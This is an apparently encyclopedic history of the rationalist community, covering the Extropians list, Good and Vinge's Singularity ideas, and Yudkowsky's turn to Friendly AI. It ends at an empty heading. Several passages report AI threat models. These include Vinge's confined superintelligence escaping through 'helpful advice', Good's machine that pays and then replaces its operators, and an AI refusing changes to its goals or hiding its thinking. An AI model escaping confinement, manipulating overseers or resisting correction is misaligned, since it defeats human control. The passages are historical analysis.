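# The rationalist community: its origins on 1990s mailing lists and its growth into an online movement about AI risk

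## What the rationalist community is and which ideas it started from

The rationalist community is a network of people who try to reason more accurately and to act more effectively on what they believe. They meet mainly on websites, especially LessWrong, a forum that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, and many of them live in the San Francisco Bay Area. A good number also belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. The community has no formal membership, and people in and near it disagree about who counts. Its members have worried for longer than almost any other group about superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Some of them were already arguing about it on mailing lists in the 1990s.

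The community's name is misleading, because its members put great weight on observation, while rationalism in philosophy is the view of René Descartes and others that reason can reach important truths without help from the senses. The community has no connection with that school. Its members also don't take Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* as their model. Yudkowsky rejected that comparison in his March 2009 essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, and applied his standard to urges, hunches and perceptions as well as to spoken claims.

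In that essay Yudkowsky used "rationality" to mean two things. Epistemic rationality means systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, which he compared to a map that is true when it matches the territory. Instrumental rationality means systematically achieving one's values, or "winning", and those values may well include other people's welfare. He took the standard for belief from probability theory and the standard for action from decision theory. In one of his examples, people sometimes judge it more likely that a man named Bill is an accountant who plays jazz than that Bill plays jazz. But every accountant who plays jazz is a jazz player, so the first cannot be more likely than the second. In general, A and B together are never more likely than A alone. Yudkowsky called beliefs that obey such laws "Bayesian", after Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century minister whose theorem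 gives the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. He conceded that nobody can carry out the full calculation for most real problems, and said this was why he needed a whole website instead of a single page of axioms.

### Transhumanism, the intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The concern with AI is older than the programme of better reasoning. It developed within transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the movement, writes in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in 1957. The modern sense came from Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California. In *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion* (1998), More offered several wordings for a definition,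 one of which said that human limits would be overcome "in the next couple of centuries".

Transhumanists discussed many routes to that end. One was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine can repair them. Another was uploading, which Bostrom describes as scanning a brain in enough detail, reconstructing its network of neurons from the scan, and running the whole structure on a powerful computer. In the 1970s and 1980s, enthusiasts for each technology mostly kept to their own organisations and had no common worldview. Superintelligence stood out among these hopes because a sufficiently capable machine could take over the research on all the others.

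The classic argument for expecting such a machine came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

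Much of this argument follows from the definition, because a machine that beats every engineer at every intellectual task must also beat them at designing machines. The definition doesn't guarantee that the improvements will be large or fast, since each new design may be harder to find than the last. Members of the community later spent years disputing this point. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He was closer on how it would be built. He expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

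Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. But excerpts in lukeprog (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, show that he also worried about it over a long period. (lukeprog was the LessWrong username of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, the community's first AI organisation.) In 1959 Good wrote that the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he explained why being ready to cut the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. Such worries predate Good; lukeprog begins with the novelist Samuel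 Butler, who in 1863 called for the destruction of all machines before they could supplant humanity.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached dates to the prospect and made "the Singularity" its usual name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, forecast that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years already, as a colleague had pointed out to him, so he added fixed limits: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The forecast relied mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge saw four ways in which it could come true:

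- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large networks, together with their users, might do the same;
- the link between person and computer might grow so close that the user counts as superhuman;
- biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge used "the Singularity" to mean the point at which our models of the future fail because minds greater than ours are driving events. He compared the change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate outcomes in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations faster still would outpace us as we outpace animals. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history decades earlier, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.

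Later writers often merged Vinge's idea with Good's. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treat "the Singularity" as a newer name for the intelligence explosion. But Good described a mechanism, machines that design better machines, while Vinge described a limit on what people can foresee. Vinge thought people might reach that limit through networks or improved brains, without any self-improving machine at the start.

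Vinge also warned in his paper that the Singularity could cause the physical extinction of humanity. He thought even worse outcomes might be possible, since superhuman machines might treat people as people treat animals. He believed that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was technically possible. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One minute for the masters would be almost two years for the prisoner, enough time to devise "helpful advice" that would happen to let the prisoner escape. He was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict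 enough to be safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. His remaining hope was to influence how the Singularity begins. He had expected amplifying human intelligence to be a safer path, but became unsure because an amplified human would still have the competitive instincts of an evolved animal.

Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies" for what would follow the Singularity. He also wrote that it might never come if either of two groups was right. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that computers cannot think as people do. Other researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most of their colleagues supposed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, while optimists put the gap at a thousand.

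Two more books were part of the shared reading. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) described a future technology that builds things atom by atom under the control of tiny, powerful computers, and asked whether people would use it to create wealth or poverty, peace or war. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would equal human beings within forty years and that biological and artificial intelligence would gradually merge. Both books were among the first ten titles on the *Extropian Principles reading list*, which members of the Extropians, a libertarian and optimistic branch of transhumanism, discussed by email in October 1997. One member, Crocker (1997), left "the obvious Drexler" out of his own suggestions.

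### How a mailing list worked

Crocker's message went to a mailing list, and most of the early discussion took place on such lists. People subscribed by writing to the program that ran the list, and then received a copy of every message, including replies, that anyone sent to the list's single email address. The messages appeared in subscribers' inboxes in order of arrival, mixed with the rest of their mail, and there were no votes or other means of sorting good messages from bad.

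A reply kept the original subject line with "Re:" in front, and the messages under one subject formed a thread. Writers quoted the lines they were answering and marked each with ">", adding another ">" for each earlier round of quoting. In the reading-list thread, for example, Crocker posted his titles at 23:44 on 12 October 1997. Ten minutes later Yudkowsky (1997) answered two other people in one message under the same heading, "Re: Extropian Principles reading list". A line from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, has two marks, a paragraph from More has one, and Yudkowsky's own words have none. More had wondered whether *The Mind's I* might be a more accessible introduction to AI than *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Yudkowsky replied that it was philosophy of consciousness, intriguing but "not core Extropy".

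Such exchanges survive because some lists kept archives. A program (Hypermail, for the Extropians list) turned each email into a web page with its author, date and subject, which anyone could read later without subscribing. The Extropians list had no public archive at first. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) told subscribers on 25 July 1996 that the list had moved to a new server and that posts were "now appearing on the archive".

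### The main dates and the evidence for them

The table shows the forums and organisations through which the community formed. Bostrom gives the date for the magazine *Extropy*, and lukeprog gives the date for the Extropians list. Most dates from 2000 onwards come from *Timeline of the rationality community*, which Issa Rice started.

| Year | Forum or organisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
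| 1988 | *Extropy* | Max More and Tom Bell (under the name Tom Morrow) publish the first issue of the magazine |
| 1991 | Extropians list | Email discussion begins among the magazine's circle |
| 1999 | Singularitarian list | A list opens for people who want to bring the Singularity about |
| 2000 | SL4 | First message on 6 February; the name stands for "Shock Level Four" |
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | The nonprofit incorporates in July; it has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013 |
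| 2006 | Overcoming Bias | The economist Robin Hanson starts a group blog in November, with Yudkowsky among the writers |
| 2009 | LessWrong | A test version goes live in February; users can post from March |
| 2017–2018 | LessWrong 2.0 | The relaunched site opens for public testing on 20 September 2017 and replaces the old one in 2018 |

The evidence for this history consists of archived messages and participants' recollections. An archived message is strong evidence of what someone wrote on a given day, before anyone knew how things would turn out, but much weaker evidence of what the silent majority of subscribers thought or what people said in private. Memoirs can supply motives and private conversations, but people write them knowing what happened later, and they misremember. For instance, a history page on LessWrong dates the creation of SL4 to "around 2001", although SL4's archive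 begins in February 2000.

Retelling an argument can also change its substance. Bostrom quotes Good's argument only up to "the last invention that man need ever make" and omits the condition that the machine be docile. Vinge had kept that condition twelve years earlier. A reader who knew only the shorter version would not realize that Good's optimism was conditional.

The archives also have a gap, so for the first five years of the list a historian has to rely largely on the magazine and on what the participants remember. In March 2012 lukeprog wrote that the Extropians' discussions from before 1998 were private, by agreement among the subscribers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had copied the archive to his own site, replied that it contained posts from 1996 and 1997, and lukeprog answered that he had probably got the year wrong. More's notice of July 1996 fits Dai's correction.

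## The Extropians: a magazine, an institute and a mailing list

The magazine *Extropy* has to substitute for the missing archive. Max More and Tom Bell, then graduate students, printed fifty copies of its first issue in August or September 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who knew some of the group and disliked much of its politics. More and Bell chose the title as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. It was a metaphor for intelligence, vitality and capacity for growth, and had no unit or formula.

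Both editors changed their names, Bell to T. O. Morrow and Max O'Connor to Max More. More said he chose his because it would be "a constant reminder to keep moving forward" (quoted in Hughes, 2002, *The Politics of Transhumanism*).

Seventeen issues appeared up to 1996. The tables of contents on Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page about the magazine, list articles on uploading, nanotechnology, cryonics, private law and wormholes, and a long series on artificial neural networks by Simon D. Levy. Several articles presented early versions of ideas that later became well known. Hal Finney, a programmer, explained electronic cash in issue 10, and Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, wrote about "smart contracts" in issue 16. According to Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers by the time it moved to the web in 1997.

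More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute as an outgrowth of the magazine. More (1997) gave the date as 1992 in *Extropy Institute*, an announcement to the mailing list. *The Subculture*, a book chapter about the group's early years, gives 1990. The magazine supports More's date, because issue 9 announced the launch and a catalogue record, Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, dates the next issue to 1993.

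The institute's conferences attracted people far better known than its founders. Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first, held in Sunnyvale in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede people. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at the second in June 1995 (More, 1997, *Extropy Institute information*). Eric Drexler gave the keynote at the third, which had 165 attendees, in San Jose in August 1997. Two more conferences followed, in 1999 and 2001. The institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment near Los Angeles. More later recalled, in a passage published in the newsletter Roots of Progress, that two graduate students had started the institute "with no money".

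### The Extropian Principles

More set out what the group stood for in the *Extropian Principles*, which he kept revising. The first version appeared in issue 6 of the magazine, version 2.0 in issue 9 and version 2.5 in issue 11. The headings changed as follows.

| Date | Principles |
|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order |
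| November 1997 | Boundless Improvement, Self-Transformation, Self-Ownership, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Spontaneous Order |
| Version 3.0 | Perpetual Progress, Self-Transformation, Practical Optimism, Intelligent Technology, Open Society, Self-Direction, Rational Thinking |

Members remembered the early set of principles by its initials, which spell "Best do it so". Version 3.0 carries a copyright date of 1998, although Hughes dates it to 2000. Hughes also has the number of principles going straight from five to seven, but More's announcement of November 1997 lists six.

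"Spontaneous order" is an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A market can match what people make to what people want without anyone planning it, because prices show buyers and sellers what is scarce. Max More wanted all of society to work this way. He told a reporter in 1995 that he favoured "a system without people in the middle telling everybody else what prices to set". The early wording called for "decentralized, voluntaristic" coordination, and some of the articles around it went much further. Issue 5 alone included "Arch-Anarchy", "Deep Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'".

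In version 3.0, "Open Society" replaced that principle. In this version More favoured the rule of law as well as the decentralisation of power, and he wrote that people could pursue extropian goals under many kinds of open social order, though not under theocracies or authoritarian or totalitarian systems. He also called the demand for freedom without responsibility "an adolescent's demand for license". Hughes read these changes as a retreat from anarchism, but noted that More's recommended reading on economics and society had changed much less. It still included David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for replacing the state with private firms.

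The document included reason from early on, but treated it as secondary. The early text recommended "reason and critical thinking" as a means of self-transformation, and a "rational, action-based optimism" in place of blind faith. Version 3.0 made Rational Thinking a principle of its own, and in his summary of it More asked Extropians to welcome criticism of their existing beliefs. LessWrong's members later asked something similar of themselves. But the summary gives no method for identifying wrong beliefs, and Yudkowsky's essays on probability and bias were largely an attempt to supply one.

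The Principles also committed Extropians to optimism. More's commentary asked for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but in the same section he favoured "surging ahead" over stagnation, and elsewhere he told readers to dismiss gloom and defeatism. This attitude would have been hard to reconcile with a belief that a new technology might kill everyone. Hughes reports that list members sometimes discussed catastrophes but generally dismissed them as easy to remedy or as acceptable risks given the rewards. His account is probably too sweeping, because in issue 12 of the magazine Hanson, Finney, Szabo, Drexler and another contributor held a forum on "nanarchy", the use of automated police and defence systems, which people in this circle had proposed as protection against the misuse of nanotechnology.

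### The list as a place of argument

Most people who thought of themselves as Extropians had never met another one and took part only through the mailing list. In March 1997, More told anyone interested how to subscribe, and membership of the institute cost $30 in the United States. By November he was describing the list as members-only, and a subscription came with membership, which cost $95, or $30 for students. The list's archive stayed public. Smaller lists served Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, the East Coast, Canada and Europe.

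Subscribers discussed much more than the future of technology, in threads such as "Ebola", "dust jokes" and "Do we differ more on values or facts?" In a typical exchange, one subscriber had heard that Mozart improves children's minds. Sandberg (1997) replied that there might well be a critical period for learning music, but that parents should play many styles instead of only Mozart.

Members made disagreement part of their identity. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Krieger, Forste and colleagues, Eric Watt Forste lists some signs of an Extropian, including disagreeing with another Extropian on at least one point and not treating authorities as the final word. He jokes that the most important sign is a dogmatic opposition to dogmatism.

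The FAQ also explains E-Prime, which is English without the verb "to be". Someone writing in E-Prime can't say that a singer's voice is the most beautiful in the world, only that they like it more than any other. This is meant to remind people that a judgement is in the speaker's head and not in the thing judged. E-Prime comes from General Semantics, a school founded by the Polish-American writer Alfred Korzybski. The comparison of beliefs to a map and the world to a territory, which Yudkowsky used on LessWrong, comes from the same school.

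Despite these ideals, Hughes describes frequent "vituperative attacks" on divergent views on the list, and reports that some women left because of what they called an adolescent, hyper-masculine way of arguing. In a poll in February and March 2002, more than 80% of the Extropians who answered were male and more than half were under thirty.

Some subscribers thought the list was all talk. In a November 1996 thread, several people proposed introducing a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine to the group. None of them did, so Yudkowsky (1996) wrote to him directly, explaining in *Nanotechnology* that "the concept of actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to the others.

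### How many people, and which ones

The LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces a searchable copy of the archive and reports about 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over some eight years. In a comment on lukeprog's timeline, Wei Dai gave the span as 1996 to 2003. The archive averages roughly 45 messages a day and 65 per author, although a small core usually writes most of the messages in forums like this.

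Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* gives a much smaller figure, describing a list with "about 100 people on it". That might fit the list's first months, or its most active writers at any one time. It can't be right for the period the essay describes, because the essay includes Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom on the list and says Bostrom joined in 1996. By March 1995, a reporter for the *Observer* had already counted about 360 paid-up members of the institute and another 500 people following the list.

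Writers have counted famous people as Extropians on the basis of very different connections. Yudkowsky and Sandberg have posts in the archive. Robin Hanson, Finney and Szabo argued on the list and also wrote for the magazine, and Dai and Bostrom took part while they were still little known. Bostrom was then a graduate student in London, and in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) he proposed a new kind of philosophy aimed at prediction.

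Others had looser ties to the group. Minsky is on Wikipedia's list of notable members, which the LessWrong post reproduces, but his clearest link is a keynote speech. Drexler spoke at two conferences and gave forecasts to the magazine. Moravec contributed two articles, and Hughes calls him a board member of the institute. Both the Wikipedia list and the Philosophy for Life essay name Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, but neither cites anything he wrote as part of the group, so his name is weak evidence about what the group was like.

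*The Subculture* wrongly counts the physicist Richard Feynman among the magazine's subscribers. He died in February 1988, months before the first issue. His son Carl contributed a humorous advertisement to issue 13, which may explain the confusion.

Stories about Bitcoin have been exaggerated in a similar way. It remains unknown who created Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, but More credits Finney "and several other extropians", and the Philosophy for Life essay calls Finney, Szabo and Dai the inventors of cryptocurrency. All three had worked on the problem, and Finney received the first Bitcoin transaction.

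### Idea futures

Later rationalists took the practice of attaching numbers to predictions further than any other Extropian habit. Hanson was its main theorist, and his article "Idea Futures: Encouraging an Honest Consensus" appeared in issue 8. He wanted people to trade on disputed questions as they trade on the price of wheat, so that those who were right would make money and the market price would show what informed people believed.

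Suppose a coupon pays $1 if a computer beats the world chess champion by a certain date, and nothing otherwise. If the coupon sells for 30 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 50% values it at 50 cents and expects to make 20 cents by buying one. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% also expects to make 20 cents by selling one, since he takes in 30 cents and expects to pay out 10. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until neither side wants to trade any more. If the price settles at 30 cents, it can serve as a collective estimate that the chance is 30%.

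The price only approximates a probability, because rich traders move it more than poor ones and some people bet for fun. It also understates the probability of distant events. At 5% interest, a dollar due in twenty years is worth about 38 cents today, so a 30% chance of receiving it is worth about 11 cents, which a careless reader would take for a probability of 11%. Stakes that earn interest while the traders wait can correct for this. The method works worst on human extinction, the question that came to matter most to Hanson's later readers, because nobody would be left to collect and no correction can fix that.

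Betting has a great advantage over ordinary argument, because someone who talks confidently but won't bet shows that they may be less sure than they sound. Hanson's scheme was also put into practice quite early, and Duane Hewitt wrote about idea futures on the web in issue 16 of *Extropy*.

### The forecasts and how they turned out

Extropians also estimated when the technologies they hoped for would arrive. "Future Forecasts", in issue 15, collected estimates from seven people: Drexler, Szabo, More, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, the cryonics executive Stephen Bridge, the computer scientist Mark Miller and the futurist FM-2030. Their forecasts covered indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that mine asteroids, among other technologies.

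Drexler did worst in a later comparison of the seven. In 1995 he expected that by 2026 people would have built machines able to make almost anything atom by atom, revived frozen patients and uploaded human minds. None of this has happened. Any of the others who expected indefinite lifespans or machines reproducing on the asteroids by now was also wrong.

Drexler made a similar mistake in a 1993 forecast, which Elon University keeps in its collection of early predictions. He expected the parts of computers to shrink to the size of molecules around 2015, so that a million 1993 supercomputers would fit in a pocket. A 2015 phone roughly matched one. His record on software is better. In *Engines of Creation* he expected a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, and the World Wide Web opened to the public five years after the book came out. Drexler's admirers value him for working out what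 physics permits, and a wrong date doesn't refute that kind of work. But his dates for nanotechnology, the part that anyone can check within a lifetime, were bad.

The FAQ on Extropianism shows how such dates came about. Its most common guess for the near edge of the Singularity is 2035, and the main argument compares computers with the brain:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection can fire up to 1,000 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁷ bits per second.
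2. A personal computer of 1998 handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits per second. Hiring one engineer cost as much as about 100 such machines, which together managed about 2 × 10¹².
3. The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of about 50,000.
4. Computing power per dollar had been doubling every two years, and sixteen doublings multiply it by about 65,000. Sixteen doublings take 32 years, which leads to 2030.

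The calculation is easy to follow, but its assumptions are open to challenge. It uses the highest rate at which a connection can fire and treats a bit handled by a chip as equal to a signal in the brain. A larger gap is that it leaves out how anyone would find the right program. Even so, the guess of 2035 has held up far better than any of the predictions about assemblers. By 2002, members of the list expected change sooner. When a poll asked for the year of the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future, the average answer was 2017.

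Some subscribers knew that forecasts with dates can look foolish. In a December 1996 post titled *PREDICTION*, one of them went through an article full of confident extrapolations and recommended it to anyone who liked to give dates. The subscriber wrote "Good move" about a drawing of a lunar colony that had no year attached.

### Cryonics as a bet

Cryonics involved the same reasoning, with a person's own life at stake. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer who also wrote about uploading for the magazine, summed up the choice in a table of four boxes. If you sign up and cryonics works, you live. In the other three boxes, where cryonics fails or you didn't sign up, you are dead, so only signing up gives you a chance to live.

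The table leaves out money. With money included, whether to sign up depends on the odds of revival. Someone who would pay $5 million for a second life and faces a cost of $50,000 should sign up only if the chance of revival is above 1%. A later editor of the FAQ compared Merkle's table to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible gain is so large. The two arguments are similar, but evidence can inform an estimate of the chance of repairing a brain. The FAQ's evidence was that freezing with the methods of the time mostly left large cracks between cells, with edges that still fitted together like a jigsaw. Merkle also proposed a trial that would freeze a number of patients, wait 150 years and see how many could be revived, with everyone else as the control group.

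More was reportedly the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics company Alcor, and he later ran a leading cryonics organisation for a decade. Others came to the Extropians through cryonics. Regina Pancake, who worked for a company that made props for science fiction films, signed up for cryonics after a car crash and then became an Extropian.

### What reporters and critics saw

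Ed Regis, a journalist who attended the first conference, wrote about the Extropians for *Wired* in 1994, and Hughes credits the article with making the group much better known. The following March, the London *Observer* put them on its cover. The story, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan sat in on a meeting in a Los Angeles apartment, where one member said he hoped to have several bodies after uploading his mind, then hit the low ceiling while demonstrating the leaping Extropian handshake. Max More argued that private owners of the air and the oceans would have a reason to stop people polluting them.

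McClellan found Max More calm and unnervingly persuasive. He also noticed that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas, which critics who treated the group as a curiosity tended to miss.

Those critics concentrated on its politics. Paulina Borsook, a *Wired* contributor, accused More of selfishness, elitism and escapism in an online debate in 1996, and the critic Mark Dery wrote of the "body-loathing" of people who wanted to leave their flesh behind. Goertzel thought the combination of radical technological optimism and libertarian politics made the movement unique, and called it "libertarian transhumanism". A 1993 exchange between Dery and Moravec disturbed him most. Dery asked what robots would mean for society, and Moravec answered that what people did hardly mattered, since "they're going to be left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel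 acknowledged that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and that More's own ideal was a benevolent superman. He still wondered how seriously Extropians took the promise that the benefits would reach everyone else. More had told McClellan that they would in the long run.

The description of the group as libertarian is accurate. In the 2002 poll 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and Hughes counted another 15% as supporters of other political visions, mostly with a minimal state. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the respondents were volunteers and Hughes was arguing for a more democratic transhumanism. But by the late 1990s a growing number of people on the list were not libertarians, and in 1997 Bostrom organised the World Transhumanist Association partly for them.

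### After the institute

The institute's board closed it in 2006, saying its mission was essentially complete, but the discussion continued by email. Some years earlier, after technical trouble with the old list, members had rebuilt it on a new platform as extropy-chat, with many of the same people writing. The list is still running, and the old and new archives together hold about 256,000 messages from more than twenty years.

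Some of the early Extropians still argue with one another. In January 2026, Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reported on a debate about the future of AI between More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More, an artist married to More. Vita-More told the others that they were all good people who had known each other for decades, but were "not aligned".

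## How Eliezer Yudkowsky turned from hastening superintelligence to warning about it

When Yudkowsky joined the Extropians' discussions as a teenager, he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. On 18 November 1996, at seventeen, he announced two new web pages to the list that he thought would interest everyone on Earth (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). One dealt with ways to enhance human intelligence. In the other, "Staring into the Singularity", he tried to convince readers that they could not comprehend minds smarter than their own. He also offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. He called it interim because he thought that nobody yet knew what life was for and that a superintelligence could find out.

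He had little patience with people who feared such a mind. A month later a subscriber wrote that people annoyed him daily, even with his IQ of 160, and wondered how an AI with an IQ of 1600 would keep from starting Armageddon. Yudkowsky's reply, *SI* (1996), quoted a clergyman who had described heaven as an enormous walled city with streets of gold and no slums. His point was that both men had taken something familiar and made it bigger. This is a fair answer to the subscriber's fear, because irritation is a human emotion, but it doesn't address the fear that a machine might kill people without feeling anything about them.

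By 1998 Yudkowsky took that second fear seriously. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), posted on 7 September, he recalled being certain that "the Powers", Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and assuming that they would therefore spare him and make him one of them. He was still sure they would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". They might do so because they had a more efficient use for the matter, even if they didn't see people as a threat.

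At eighteen, Yudkowsky had already described the danger he later became famous for warning about, but he favoured going ahead anyway. He wrote that every earlier generation had died and that humanity would certainly be dead in a billion years too, and he asked whether it was so horrible if it died giving birth to something greater. Some generation would sooner or later have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and he saw no reason to put the choice off. He said his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change if the odds of the various outcomes moved anywhere between 0% and 90%.

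### The argument that a smarter mind would be a better one

His calm depended on a theory of ethics, which he set out most fully in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral questions have true answers, just as factual questions do.
2. True beliefs last longer than false ones in a growing mind, because the rest of what it learns supports them.
3. An AI that improves itself will rewrite its own design many times. A goal that somebody simply put there, with no reasons behind it, has to survive every rewriting, and if it disappears once, nothing will bring it back.
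4. The goals left at the end will therefore be the ones with good reasons behind them, and the superintelligence will act on those.

Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that there was some level of intelligence at which the reasoned goals were certain to win, at least in the kind of AI that people could design. As evidence, he pointed out that clever people already replace the goals evolution gave them with their own. He considered it only "very slightly plausible" that a superintelligence would keep arbitrary goals, such as ones its programmers had chosen, and warned that trying to make it do so would be incredibly dangerous, though within three years he was working on how to do something very similar. He also admitted that when he had called the Powers ethical, he hadn't had "the faintest idea" what "ethical" meant.

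He had a second argument in case there were no moral truths to find. If nothing matters, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility can't count for or against any plan. Even a small chance that something matters is therefore enough to make building a superintelligence the better choice, provided that building one would be better than not building one if something does matter.

The arithmetic is correct, but the list of cases is incomplete. Things might matter to people because of how human beings are made, even though no argument could make every possible mind care about them. A superintelligence could then understand suffering perfectly and have no wish to prevent it. Suppose this case is as likely as the one where moral truth would motivate every mind, that building a superintelligence is worth −100 in the first case and +50 in the second, and that not building it is worth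 0 in both. Building it then has an expected value of −25, and neither case cancels out of the calculation. Yudkowsky found this gap himself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of several essays he wrote in 2008 about his early mistakes, he explained that he had confused a logic that could compel any mind with what human beings mean by "right".

The other steps have some truth in them, since it takes intelligence to foresee who will get hurt. Yudkowsky recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral* that he had used his intelligence to work out his code of ethics, so the connection between the two had seemed obvious to him. But clever and less clever people start with much the same emotions, so comparing them reveals little about a mind without those emotions.

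The third step also overlooks that an AI able to control its own redesign would judge the new design by its present goals. An AI with the goal of making paperclips would predict that a version of itself without that goal would make fewer, and it would reject the change. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2004, when he wrote that an AI built to pursue one fixed goal would not let anyone tamper with that goal.

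### Friendly AI as a precaution

Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten superintelligence. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) described the beliefs of people who work to bring about the Singularity. He expected nanotechnology to lead to a short, planet-wide war, and wanted superintelligence to arrive first because an intelligence can at least have a conscience. He also opposed delay because 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted his four grandparents, who were all still alive, to survive.

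Yudkowsky nevertheless opposed any attempt to suppress nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the Western democracies would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists, and that fear of one technology would spread to others, including AI. He also expected people who loved one technology and feared another to spend their time sabotaging one another. He compared suppression to steering a car by shooting out its tires. He still thought a Singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal everyone could share, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age.

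Yudkowsky had once been sure that a superintelligence would be super-ethical. He now called this "probably true", said it was unknown whether such ethics would look like kindness, and added that "the invention of Friendly AI" had complicated the question. The document is dated 1 January 2000, but he revised it on 19 April 2001, so it is good evidence of what he was willing to publish in spring 2001 but weaker evidence of what he thought at the start of 2000.

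Two months after that revision the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a work almost as long as a book. Friendly AI, as he defined it, is AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, and that stays this way however powerful it becomes. He divided the task into three problems:

- *content*: getting particular decisions right;
- *acquisition*: enabling the AI to learn what counts as Friendly;
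- *structure*: making the AI want to learn it.

Yudkowsky thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He believed that programmers would almost certainly make mistakes about content, and that an AI that wanted to get things right would help correct them. In 1998 he had expected good goals to emerge without anyone's help, but now he wanted to design a mind that would look for them.

Yudkowsky also changed what he counted as a cautious assumption. A cautious investor in a toll bridge assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use it, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted to plan like the engineer. He assumed that the AI would improve itself very quickly, that nobody would be able to shut it down, that it could hide its thinking, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors.

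Yudkowsky suggested giving the AI the goal of respecting each person's choices. It should not cause pain, death or alteration that someone doesn't want, and it should try to do what people ask of it. In the most extreme version, which he called the Sysop Scenario, a superintelligence would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Killing someone without their consent would then be as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He expected the first self-improving AI to have nearly absolute physical power over the world, whether or not it used that power. He argued that people are right to distrust humans with power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, but that a designed mind need not have that tendency.

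### The step that broke the argument

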